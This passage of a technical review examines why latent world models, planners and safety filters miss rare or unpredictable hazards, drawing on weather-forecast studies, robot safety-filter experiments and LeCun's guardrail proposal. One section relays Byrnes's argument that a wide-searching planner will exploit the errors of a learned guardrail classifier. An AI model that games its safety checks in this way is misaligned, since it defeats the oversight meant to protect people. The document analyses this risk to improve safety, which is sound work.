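Suppose the planner adds a penalty of 1,000 to any state within 1 unit of the crashed one. The predicted mean state is 9.9 units away, so its penalty is 0. With a 0.01 chance of a crash, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If a detour adds a penalty of 5, the planner should take it, but a planner that uses the mean will drive on.

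This can happen even when the event isn't rare. At a 50% chance of a crash, the prediction is 5 and the cost is still 0. The cost becomes 1,000 only when the chance reaches 90%. Averaging therefore mainly affects unpredictable events. If an overturned lorry makes a crash certain, and the predictor has learned this from the recordings, the mean is the crashed state, even if the recordings contain few such lorries.

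If the cost rises linearly from the safe state to the crashed one, the cost of the mean state equals the expected cost. Many of these planners instead use the squared distance to a goal, which can make the cost of the mean much lower than the expected cost. For example, if the goal is the safe state and there is a 1% chance of a crash at distance 10, the cost of the mean is 0.1² = 0.01, while the expected cost is 0.01 × 10² = 1.

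Averaging can also introduce a danger that is in none of the possible futures. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes a robot that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes runs through the obstacle.

### Information that the encoder has and the predictor loses

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much prediction worsens planning. They ran 300 action sequences from the same starting point in a simulator and ranked them by how close each came to the goal. They compared this ranking with two others, one based on LeWorldModel's predicted final latent states and one based on encodings of the frames that actually resulted.

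On Reacher, the simulated two-joint arm, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.46 for the predicted states and 0.98 for the encoded ones. On Push-T, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.63. The encoded states therefore contained much more of the information needed for planning than the predicted states did. These tasks contain no rare hazards and little randomness, so the lost information probably comes more from ordinary prediction errors than from averaging over chance events.

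Squared error can also reduce the differences between actions. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true differences, so that c = 1 means the directions match, and let g be the size of the predicted differences relative to the true ones. Min and colleagues show that the relative error is

1 + g² − 2gc,

which is lowest at g = c when c is positive. A predictor with c = 0.3 therefore gets its lowest loss by shrinking the differences to 30% of their true size. Braking and driving on then seem to have more similar outcomes than they really do.

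### Predictors that represent several futures

A probabilistic predictor outputs a distribution over next latent states instead of one point, but the type of distribution matters.

The simplest change is to have the predictor learn a Gaussian's spread as well as its centre, as one version of Huang's VJEPA does. In the 1% example, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. The crash lies about 10 standard deviations from that mean, so the Gaussian gives it almost no probability. The model correctly represents that the outcome is uncertain, but not that the uncertainty comes from a possible crash.

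MDN-VJEPA uses a mixture of K Gaussians instead:

p(z′ | z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z′; μₖ, Σₖ).

Each component has its own probability πₖ, so one can represent the safe state with probability 0.99 and another the crash with probability 0.01. Huang also makes each component describe a whole trajectory. Otherwise, a rollout might combine incompatible futures, with the robot passing on the left in one frame and on the right in the next.

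The Dreamer agents draw part of the latent state at random at every step. Early versions use Gaussian variables and later ones use categorical variables, which take one of a fixed number of values. One of those values can represent a crash and have a 1% probability. The Gaussian version can also represent a rare crash, since the rest of the network can learn to treat the highest 1% of draws as one.

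Flow matching turns random noise into a possible future. During training, the network receives a blend of noise x₀ and a real future x₁,

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁,

and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. This loss is a squared error too, but the average direction depends on where the blended point lies, so different noise can lead to different futures. In the one-dimensional example, a perfectly trained flow would send noise above 2.33 (the top 1% of a Gaussian) to the crash and everything else to the safe state.

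An ensemble is a group of predictors trained separately. If each one minimises squared error on plenty of data, they all predict 0.1. Disagreement between them is more useful when examples are scarce, as with the overturned lorry, because they may then generalise differently.

The table applies each method to the 1% example, assuming perfect training:

| Predictor | Predicted next state | Calculated cost (true value: 10) |
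|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ensemble of deterministic predictors | 0.1 from every member | 0 |
| Single Gaussian with learned spread | About 0.1 ± 1 | Practically 0 |
| Gaussian mixture or categorical | 0 with probability 99%, 10 with 1% | 10 |
| Flow matching | 0 with probability 99%, 10 with 1% | 10 |

### How far these predictors have been tested

*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) applied flow matching to features from DINOv3, a frozen vision network. In an artificial test, two shapes move around a box. Whenever one hits a wall, it either bounces normally or reverses, with equal probability. The researchers could list every possible future and check whether the model's samples covered them. The model covered the possibilities better than deterministic predictors did, but neither outcome of a collision was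 rare.

Another test used driving recordings and scored object detection by the best of several sampled futures. This rewards a model for including the right future among its samples. It doesn't measure whether a crash appears in 1% or 20% of them, and a planner needs that frequency.

JEPA developers have also started to use the method. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) replaces the deterministic predictor of a JEPA with flow matching. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) reports that a similar change raised average task success from 86% to 92% with clean images and from 67% to 86% with visual noise. These experiments measured robustness to noise and didn't test rare outcomes.

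Two problems remain even with a suitable distribution. The first is that training does little to correct errors in small probabilities. Suppose a hazard has a probability of one in 10,000 and a mixture model assigns it one in a million. The model's average log-likelihood loss, which it is trained to minimize, rises by only about 0.0004. This is erasure in the third sense, where the model includes the hazard but gives it too low a probability.

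The second is that the encoder can still discard an unpredictable hazard, as it did with Pendharkar's patch. In a toy experiment, Huang's VJEPA also filtered out large random distractors, as intended. If the encoder discards a hazard, even a perfect predictor's distribution of latent states won't include it.

### Fifty samples usually miss a 1% event

Planners normally use such a distribution by drawing samples from it. The chance that 50 independent samples contain no example of a 1% event is

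0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

The planner will therefore estimate the expected cost of the crash as 0 about 60% of the time. In 31% of cases, the sample contains exactly one crash and the estimate is 1,000/50 = 20. The estimate can never be the correct value, 10, because it is always a multiple of 20.

A planner that compares many options makes this worse, because it picks the one with the best score. If all 256 trajectories in a library carried the same 1% risk of a crash, about 155 of them would show no crash in 50 samples each, and the planner would pick one of those. It would take about 300 samples per trajectory to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, or about 30,000 for a hazard with a probability of one in 10,000. More efficient sampling can reduce these numbers.

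### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

The best measurements of how well mean prediction captures extremes come from weather forecasting. Unlike JEPAs, AI weather models forecast physical quantities such as temperature and wind. These targets are fixed, so no encoder can remove a heatwave from them. But many of these models are deterministic and trained on squared error, like most JEPA predictors.

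*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast trains on squared error, for which the best prediction is the mean of the possible outcomes. The other two train on absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median, which also leaves out unlikely extremes. The paper tested the models on weather from 2018 and 2020 that broke a local record for the calendar month. The records were the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for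 many of the heat records.

Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length, especially in short-range forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. In the final version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), the AI models' errors grow almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, which Zhang and colleagues compare to a soft cap on the predictions.

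Zhang and colleagues show the size of this bias in plots rather than numbers. In their slides from May 2026, which cover records broken by up to 6 kelvin or 6 metres per second, the plot scales for two-day forecasts extend to 5 kelvin too cool for heat records, 10 kelvin too warm for cold records and 12 metres per second too slow for wind records. These are rough limits for the plotted averages, not typical errors.

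### How much of this comes from predicting the mean?

Zhang and colleagues interpret the growing bias as evidence that the models can't extrapolate beyond their training data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect forecast of the mean would produce this bias.

For example, suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The ideal mean forecast is 38 °C, and so is the ideal median forecast. Now consider only the days when the temperature breaks the record:

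| Days included | Average actual temperature | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Above the record | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| At least 2 °C above it | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| At least 4 °C above it | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The underestimate grows almost linearly, as it does in the real forecasts, even though nothing is wrong with this forecast. HRES doesn't have the same bias because it simulates one possible future instead of averaging the possible futures.

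This is a good defence of the AI models as forecasters of the mean. But it doesn't make the mean safer to plan with, because someone who sees only the 38 °C forecast still gets no warning of a record temperature.

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison also measured the AI models' errors against ERA5, but those of HRES against the European centre's own analysis of current conditions, from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and measured both kinds of model against each dataset. These are the typical errors (root mean square) on records two days ahead:

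| Records, as defined by ERA5 | Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the centre's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K |
| Heat | GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K |
| Cold | HRES | 2.51 K | 1.25 K |
| Cold | GraphCast | 2.00 K | 1.69 K |
| Wind | HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind | GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For temperature, the better model depends on which dataset is used as the ground truth, but HRES has the smaller error for wind with either dataset.

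### Whether probabilistic forecasts do better

*Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, June 2026) reported that Zhang's team suspected probabilistic AI models would have similar trouble with record-breaking weather. Two studies from October 2026 suggest otherwise, at least for temperature.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European centre's physics ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction to the ensemble. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same day. The physics ensemble contains 50 runs of a simulation from slightly different starting conditions, and the AI models generate 56 and 64 forecasts.

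| Heat records in 2022 | Physics ensemble | Corrected physics ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in probability score, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but it forecast too many records, while the AI models predicted them at close to the right rate. The AI models' advantage was smaller when forecasts were checked against measurements from weather stations, where 50–52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Against ERA5, the results were mixed.

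Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Their main score covers only the part of the distribution beyond the record, and penalises both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI models' error on this score was 18–34% lower than the physics ensemble's for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. For wind, three of the four models did better than the physics ensemble by 16–19%, while the smallest did 29% worse.

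For heat, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record occurred, so it mostly reflects fewer false alarms. When records did occur, its overall error was 3% larger than the physics ensemble's. For cold, the models also improved on the most extreme records themselves, where WeatherNext 2's average error beyond the threshold was 0.38 K, about half that of the physics ensemble.

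Probabilistic AI models can forecast many local records, so a general cap on how extreme their predictions can be is unlikely. But the studies compare complete systems that differ in training data and design, so they don't isolate the effect of predicting a distribution instead of a mean. A local record may also resemble weather from other places in the training data. Probabilistic training can't be relied on to make up for missing examples, such as the strong cyclones left out of the training data in the gray-swan experiment.

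Weather is also a favourable case for sampling. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data for 2022, only about one in 940 combinations of place and time set a heat record. But heatwaves develop over days, so a record is often much more likely by the time the forecast begins, and an ensemble of 50 can include many of them. If another driver gives no sign of running a stop sign, the probability may stay at one in 10,000 until it happens, and a set of 50 samples would then miss it 99.5% of the time.

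## Planning and safety filtering when the latent state lacks the hazard

A planner compares actions using only the latent states that the encoder and predictor produce. If the predicted states omit a hazard, the planner can avoid it only by chance, and searching for the best-scoring plan can make a dangerous choice more likely than picking at random. Some robots have a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and substitutes a backup if it predicts a failure. But a filter that relies on the same latent states will also miss the hazard.

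### Why searching for cheap plans finds the blind spots

LeWorldModel's planner, much like V-JEPA 2's, searches with the cross-entropy method. According to Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, the planner draws 300 random sequences of five actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes lie closest to the goal in latent space, and draws 300 new sequences similar to those 30. It repeats this for 30 rounds, so each decision involves 9,000 rollouts.

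Suppose 5 of 100 candidate plans run through a hazard that the latent state doesn't represent. If those five get no better predicted scores than the rest, the planner picks one of them 5% of the time, as it would at random. But dangerous plans often score better, because the safe alternatives involve braking, waiting or taking a detour. In an original calculation, let the predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let the dangerous plans score 1 higher on average. The highest-scoring of the 100 plans is then dangerous about 34% of the time. With 10,000 candidates, 5% of them still dangerous, this rises to about 66%.

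If the model represented the hazard and the cost function penalised it heavily, plans that led to the hazard would score among the worst, and a longer search would do no harm. More computing power therefore helps when the model represents the hazard, but can lead to worse plans when it doesn't.

Prediction errors can have the same effect. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to stay out of two regions. The training data had no recordings of the car entering one of them. When a rollout took the car into that region, the model predicted that it would jump out again and land somewhere safe, so a planner could choose a route through the region as a shortcut.

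### Information the planning cost doesn't use

The planner can also fail when the latent state contains the information it needs. Singh studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel in Two-Room, where an agent has to get through a door in a dividing wall. A linear probe of the latent state explained 99% of the variance in the agent's position. But the squared latent distance, which the planner minimises, had a correlation of only 0.43 with the true distance. The squared latent distance stopped rising at a true distance of about 80 units and fell slightly beyond 120, so the planner could reduce it by moving the agent away from the goal.

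With goals 25 steps away, the agent reached 94% of them, but with goals 100 steps away it reached only 26%. Singh then changed only the cost function and left the encoder and predictor as they were:

| Cost function | Extra cost of crossing the wall, at equal distance | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between positions decoded by a probe | 0% | 88% |
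| Predicted number of steps to the goal | +24% | 98% |

The original cost function slightly favours going through the wall, even though the wall is in the scene. This is erasure in the fourth sense, where the planner ignores something that the model represents. The wall is not a hazard, but a planner could ignore a hazard in a similar way, so a developer who finds a hazard with a probe still has to check that the cost function responds to it.

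The repair worked less well on LeWorldModel's released weights, where the decoded-position cost raised success from 14% to 70% but the learned step count raised it only to 34%. Singh attributes this to a mismatch between real and predicted latent states. A step counter trained on encodings of real frames was 74% less accurate on that model's predicted states, and adding predicted states to its training only partly solved the problem. A classifier trained to recognise danger in real frames could have the same problem when it judges rollouts.

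These results come from one toy environment, with one training run per model. The squared distance can be a good guide elsewhere, since it ranked real outcomes almost perfectly on the simulated arm that Min and colleagues tested.

### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter leaves the task planner alone and intervenes only when necessary. Seo and colleagues build one from three learned parts.

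The failure classifier ℓ(z) takes a latent state and returns a positive number if the state is safe and a negative number if a failure has occurred. It learns from recordings with labelled failures.

The safety value V(z) measures how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, it satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

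where z′ is the predicted next latent state after action a. Consider a car at high speed, 10 metres from a lorry that blocks the whole road. Nothing has happened yet, so ℓ is positive, but every action leads to a crash, so V is negative. At 200 metres the car can still stop, and V is positive. The minimum also means that later progress can't make up for a crash, as it could if the formula added up rewards.

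Before each step, the filter predicts the result of the planner's proposed action. If the safety value of that result is above a small margin, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action, which is the one with the highest safety value.

The safety value and backup policy learn from rollouts, so the robot doesn't have to crash repeatedly to train them. But all three parts of the filter take the latent state as input. If a hazardous situation and a safe one have the same latent state, the filter gives them the same safety value and backup action, however well its parts were trained.

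### Overheating wax

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a safety filter on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. An ordinary colour camera shows the wax melting but not its temperature, while an infrared camera shows the temperature directly.

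The researchers recorded a human operator lifting a pan from a hotplate 180 times and trained two Dreamer world models, one on colour images alone and one on colour and infrared images. They then trained a safety filter in each model. The task policy just kept the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

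The colour-only filter often intervened early enough, but its backup action was to leave the pan where it was. In one recording of the arm lifting the pan, the filter's world model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat anyway. The model hadn't learned that lifting the pan makes it safer, so the filter had no basis for choosing to lift it.

In a simulated version, a vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but the colour images showed the damage only after it had left. The colour-only backup policy learned to stop inside the hot area, where the vehicle burned without the damage appearing in the images.

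### Measuring what the sensors reveal

To check for this problem before using a filter, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y. The mutual information between them is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the observation and H(Y | X) is what remains with it. They train a linear probe on the encoder's output and subtract its average log loss from H(Y), which gives a lower bound on I(Y; X). Dividing by H(Y) gives a score between 0 (the observation reveals nothing) and 1 (it settles the question).

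They compared this score with the probe's accuracy and with its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe frames equal weight. The second experiment in the table, with rice, used a colour camera and a touch sensor:

| | Wax, colour | Wax, infrared | Rice, colour | Rice, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, as a share of H(Y) | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
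| Balanced accuracy | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

A classifier can have high accuracy without recognising danger, because safe frames are much more common than unsafe ones. The colour camera's 87% accuracy for the wax therefore doesn't show that it is adequate. In the paper's test rollouts for the wax task, about 10% of samples were unsafe, so always answering "safe" would have been about 90% accurate, compared with 83% for the colour-only world model.

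### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was full of rice in half of the 650 training recordings and empty in the other half. Spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. The colour camera scored 0.96 because it shows a spill clearly once it has happened, but it can't show whether the bottle is full. The touch sensor on the robot's finger gives some indication of whether it is.

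The researchers ran 50 trials with a full bottle and a policy trained to spill it. They switched the filter off and recorded the predicted probability of a spill for each action chunk, a short sequence of movements. The colour-only model gave a probability below 20% for over half of the chunks that caused a spill. The model with touch gave a probability that low for only one such chunk.

Half the training bottles were full, so a reasonable estimate for a steep tilt would be around 50%. The model's probabilities were lower, which suggests that it was badly calibrated as well as uncertain.

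The mutual information score misses this problem because it only measures whether the current observation reveals a failure that has already occurred. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran each world model forward without new observations and checked whether it predicted the failure. Overall accuracy was about 98% with or without touch, but when the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

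### Two remedies, both cautious

For the wax, the researchers trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The encoder's output contained no more information about the current temperature than before, with a score of 0.15, yet the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model probably learned from the infrared targets how lifting the pan affects the temperature.

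The filter that had infrared only during training compensated by lifting earlier than necessary. The researchers counted the wax as overheated when its brightness in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The filter with an infrared camera intervened at an average brightness of 0.70. The filter that had infrared only during training intervened at 0.52 on average, with much more variation between trials.

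For the rice task, the researchers left the world models unchanged and lowered the predicted spill probability at which the robot stops pouring. They used 50 recorded spills to choose thresholds that should let about 12% of spills through: 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled 14% of the time with either model. The colour-only filter matched the other's spill rate by blocking most harmless pours. With an empty bottle, it let the robot pour in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

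Both remedies require examples of the failure, which are easy to produce with wax and rice but much harder to get for a disaster that has never happened.

### What the sensors lack and what the encoder drops

A low score on the encoder's output has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. If X is the observation and Z is the latent state that the encoder computes from it, the missing information splits into two parts:

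H(Y) − I(Y; Z) = [H(Y) − I(Y; X)] + [I(Y; X) − I(Y; Z)].

The first bracket is what the sensors never captured, and the second is what the encoder dropped. A developer can estimate the size of each by training a large classifier directly on the raw images and comparing it with a probe on the latent states. If the classifier detects the hazard and the probe doesn't, either the encoder dropped the information or the probe failed to read it, and a different training objective may help. If neither detects the hazard but an infrared camera does, the robot needs that camera, at least during training.

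Kim and colleagues measured only the encoder's output, so their score alone doesn't show whether the camera missed the hazard or the encoder dropped it. In the wax task, the camera is the more likely cause, because the encoder was also trained on the failure classifier's error, which directly favored keeping any visible sign of overheating. In the maze that Mootz and colleagues built, the encoder dropped a clearly visible block, so a better camera wouldn't have helped.

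The rice task shows that a hazard may be unpredictable only because a sensor is missing. Whether a tilted bottle will spill is largely unpredictable with a colour camera but mostly predictable with touch. For a JEPA, an extra sensor might therefore help both by revealing the hazard and by making it predictable enough for the training objective to favour keeping it. These experiments didn't test this. The wax model reconstructed images. The rice model learned by latent prediction, but its encoder was frozen, so the prediction error couldn't have removed anything from the encoder's output.

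### Treating uncertainty as a danger

Seo and colleagues' filter also avoids situations in which the world model's predictions are unreliable. They train a small ensemble of extra predictors on the same latent transitions. Each one outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty is

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of their individual H,

where H is a version of entropy. If all members predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms cancel and u is 0. If each confidently predicts something different, u is large. The measure is meant to capture what the model hasn't learned and to ignore randomness that no amount of data would remove. When u exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, even if the classifier calls it safe.

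The main simulated test had a robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| | No filter | Standard filter | Uncertainty-aware filter | Version that also counts randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 41% | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| Finished safely | 58% | 68% | 72% | 54% |
| Ran out of time | 1% | 1% | 8% | 28% |
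| Actions the filter replaced | 0% | 7% | 38% | 51% |

The uncertainty-aware filter had a third fewer failures than the standard one, but it intervened about five times as often, and one in five attempts still failed. On a real Jenga tower, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had previously collapsed it, and the uncertainty-aware filter again prevented more collapses than the standard one.

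In a simpler test, a simulated car had to avoid a region that appeared in none of its 1,000 training trajectories. The uncertainty-aware filter separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94%, compared with 77% for a filter that only checked whether the predicted latent state looked unusual. As with the car that jumped to safety, a wrong prediction can produce an ordinary latent state, so the filter has to check both the transition and the predicted state.

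### When uncertainty can reveal a merged hazard

Suppose the encoder gives a road with black ice the same latent state as a wet road. Every member of the ensemble then receives the same input in both cases, so u is the same and the filter must flag both roads or neither. Since the recordings contain plenty of wet roads, the members' predictions will agree, and the filter will let the car drive on.

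Adding some recordings of skids may not help. With enough data, the ensemble members agree about how uncertain the outcome is, and u subtracts that uncertainty. The version of u that also counts randomness might respond, but it left 28% of attempts unfinished in the block test.

Uncertainty is more useful when the encoder gives the hazard an unfamiliar latent state. An overturned lorry might get one, provided the encoder distinguishes it from an empty road. If the encoder gives both situations the same latent state, the filter can still flag an action that is unfamiliar in both, such as driving onto the verge, but it would be responding to the action rather than the hazard.

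Seo and colleagues tested hazards that their cameras could show, so they did not measure what happens when the latent state merges a hazard with safe states. They acknowledge that the model can mispredict even a familiar transition, and that their safety value reflects the expected outcome rather than the worst one.

### Can hard-wired guardrails make the agent safe?

Yann LeCun argues that agents of this kind can be safer than language models because they check a plan's consequences before acting. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, describes a planner that minimises a task cost plus guardrail costs on the predicted states along the way:

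C(z_T) + Σₜ G(zₜ).

According to Meta AI, part of the cost in the 2022 design is hard-wired and can't be trained, and it covers things like damage to the agent and breaches of fixed behavioural rules. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a talk by Yann LeCun, reports that he expects such systems to be safe by construction and compares the task to making aeroplanes safe. A 金融界 news report, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), says that in Seoul that October he acknowledged the task isn't simple but called it a solvable engineering problem.

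The rule G is a function of the latent state, so if a hazard and a safe situation have the same latent state z, G(z) is the same for both, whatever formula the designer chooses. Making G immutable stops training from weakening the rule, but its input still comes from a learned encoder. The same Brown lecture lists the ability to ignore unpredictable details as an advantage of JEPAs, but some hazards are unpredictable details.

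The safety rule is also hard to write. "Stay two metres away from pedestrians" requires a distance, and no fixed coordinate of a learned latent state contains one. Klindt and colleagues showed that even an ideal encoder recovers the true variables only up to a rotation. A component such as a probe or a failure classifier therefore has to translate the latent state into quantities the rule can use, and that component normally has to be trained.

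Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, adds that a planner will tend to find the cases such a classifier gets wrong. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he imagines a frozen network that scores video frames for human happiness. An agent that searches widely enough might find odd images that score very highly and prefer them to happy people. Byrnes argues this without measurements and is mainly concerned with far more capable agents. But a guardrail that relies on a learned classifier has the same weakness, and the planner in Singh's study already tries 9,000 rollouts per decision.

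The best reply is that LeCun's full proposal includes more than a cost function applied to a single predicted future. In lecture slides from MIT, LeCun (2023) includes variables that generate a set of plausible futures and notes that the agent can plan for the worst of them. Some guardrails also don't need a general-purpose encoder. The 2022 paper, which Byrnes quotes at length, lists direct measurements such as excessive force and dangerous heat. A designer who knows which outcomes a guardrail should prevent can also train the encoder to represent them, as Kim and colleagues did with their failure labels.

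This is a good reply for hazards that somebody has thought of. An infrared camera and a temperature limit would protect the wax. But a force sensor registers a collision only when it happens, so avoiding one still depends on the world model's predictions. An agent that always planned for the worst case could never drive, because an oncoming car could always swerve. It needs some estimate of how likely the swerve is. In the Brown lecture, however, LeCun advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones, which score how compatible an outcome is with the present without having to give it a probability.

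The wax experiment comes closest to testing the objection directly. Both filters had the same rule and training method, and both checked predicted states before acting. The filter with infrared images protected the wax in all 20 trials, while the one without them protected it in three.

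## Training methods that give rare events more weight

A planner or safety filter can only respond to hazards that the world model has learned, so one remedy is to give hazards more weight in training. Developers can repeat rare recordings, make errors on them count for more, search for situations where the model fails, or generate synthetic examples of disasters. These methods help mainly when the model misses an event because it is rare, rather than because it is unpredictable or the sensors can't detect it.

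### Oversampling a hazard 1,000-fold

Oversampling means drawing rare examples more often than they occur in the recordings. Suppose a hazard occurs in one step in 10,000 and the developer draws it 1,000 times as often. For every 9,999 ordinary steps, training now includes 1,000 draws of the hazard instead of one, so its share of the samples is

1,000 / 10,999 ≈ 9.1%.

A model that fits these samples well learns a probability of 9.1%, about 900 times too high. If the hazard carries a penalty of 1,000,000, the expected penalty per step rises from 100 to about 91,000, and the planner will take almost any detour to avoid it. The learned odds, p/(1 − p), are 1,000 times too high in every situation, so a true risk of 1% becomes 91%.

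Multiplying the loss on each hazard sample by 1,000 has the same effect on average as repeating the sample 1,000 times. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) uses a milder version of this weighting to train a driving policy. Ordinary samples have a weight of 1, and samples in which the recorded driver brakes or pulls away have larger weights.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe two ways to correct the probability. Their example dataset has 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, and the two countries were at war in only 1,042 of them.

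The output correction leaves training alone and adjusts the model's answer afterwards. If the model gives a probability p̂ after k-fold oversampling, the corrected probability is

p = p̂ / (p̂ + k(1 − p̂)).

With p̂ = 9.1% and k = 1,000, this gives 1 in 10,000 again.

The loss correction multiplies each sample's loss by its true share divided by its share in training. That is about 0.0011 for hazard samples and 1.1 for all others. The two corrections give the same probability here but have different effects on training:

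| | No oversampling | Oversampling only | With loss correction | With output correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 40 that contain the hazard | 0.4% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Hazard's share of the total loss weight | 0.01% | 9.1% | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| Probability the planner receives | 0.01% | 9.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The loss correction makes training steadier, because nearly every batch contains the hazard, but it cancels the extra emphasis. A model with limited capacity therefore still reduces its loss very little by representing the hazard. The output correction keeps the emphasis, so it is the better choice if the aim is to make the model learn the hazard. King and Zeng add that the output correction depends more on the model having the right form.

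Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, were early to apply this kind of correction to an agent's training. They simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once every 1,460 days. Their algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days and weighted each outcome by its true probability divided by its altered one. The algorithm estimated the network's long-run value much faster than standard learning, which eventually reached the same answer.

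The algorithm sets how often a rare event occurs in simulation by how much the event contributes to the value, not by its real frequency. An event responsible for 99% of the expected cost would occur in roughly 99% of simulated steps. But the method needs the event's true rate and a simulator that already produces the event correctly.

### Oversampling situations or outcomes

The probability needs correcting only if the developer selects samples by what happens next. In the earlier dataset, one of the 1,000 recordings of a car pulling out ends in a crash. Repeating all 1,000 trains the model more on cars pulling out but leaves the crash rate at one in 1,000. Repeating only the crash recording 1,000 times raises the rate to about 50%.

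Selecting data by outcome can also introduce unrelated differences between the groups. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a hospital with a random sample of the population. The patients have cancer, but they have also sought medical care. Similarly, crash videos can come from different types of camera than ordinary driving data, for example, and a model may learn to associate the camera with crashing. That could be why the model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* predicted more false collisions on ordinary clips from the accident dataset than on nuScenes, although only a few clips account for the difference.

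Oversampling outcomes works poorly for a deterministic predictor. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a crash, the planner penalised only predictions above 9 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (crashed). Repeating the crash 100 times raises the predicted mean from 0.1 to about 5, which still incurs no penalty. It takes about 900 repetitions to raise the mean above 9, and then the model predicts a near-crash every time. The output correction can't fix this, because the model doesn't output a probability.

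### Representing the hazard and estimating its probability

Developers usually oversample rare events to help the model recognise a hazard, but planning also requires an estimate of how likely the hazard is. These two aims can require different training data.

Research on image classification suggests that models often don't need rebalanced data to learn features that work for rare classes. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes a 2020 finding by Kang and colleagues that features learned with ordinary sampling can support good recognition of rare classes if one retrains only the final classifier on balanced data. Rebalancing the data for the whole model can hurt, as in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (2026), where sampling all classes about equally often gave the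 lowest overall accuracy of the methods compared.

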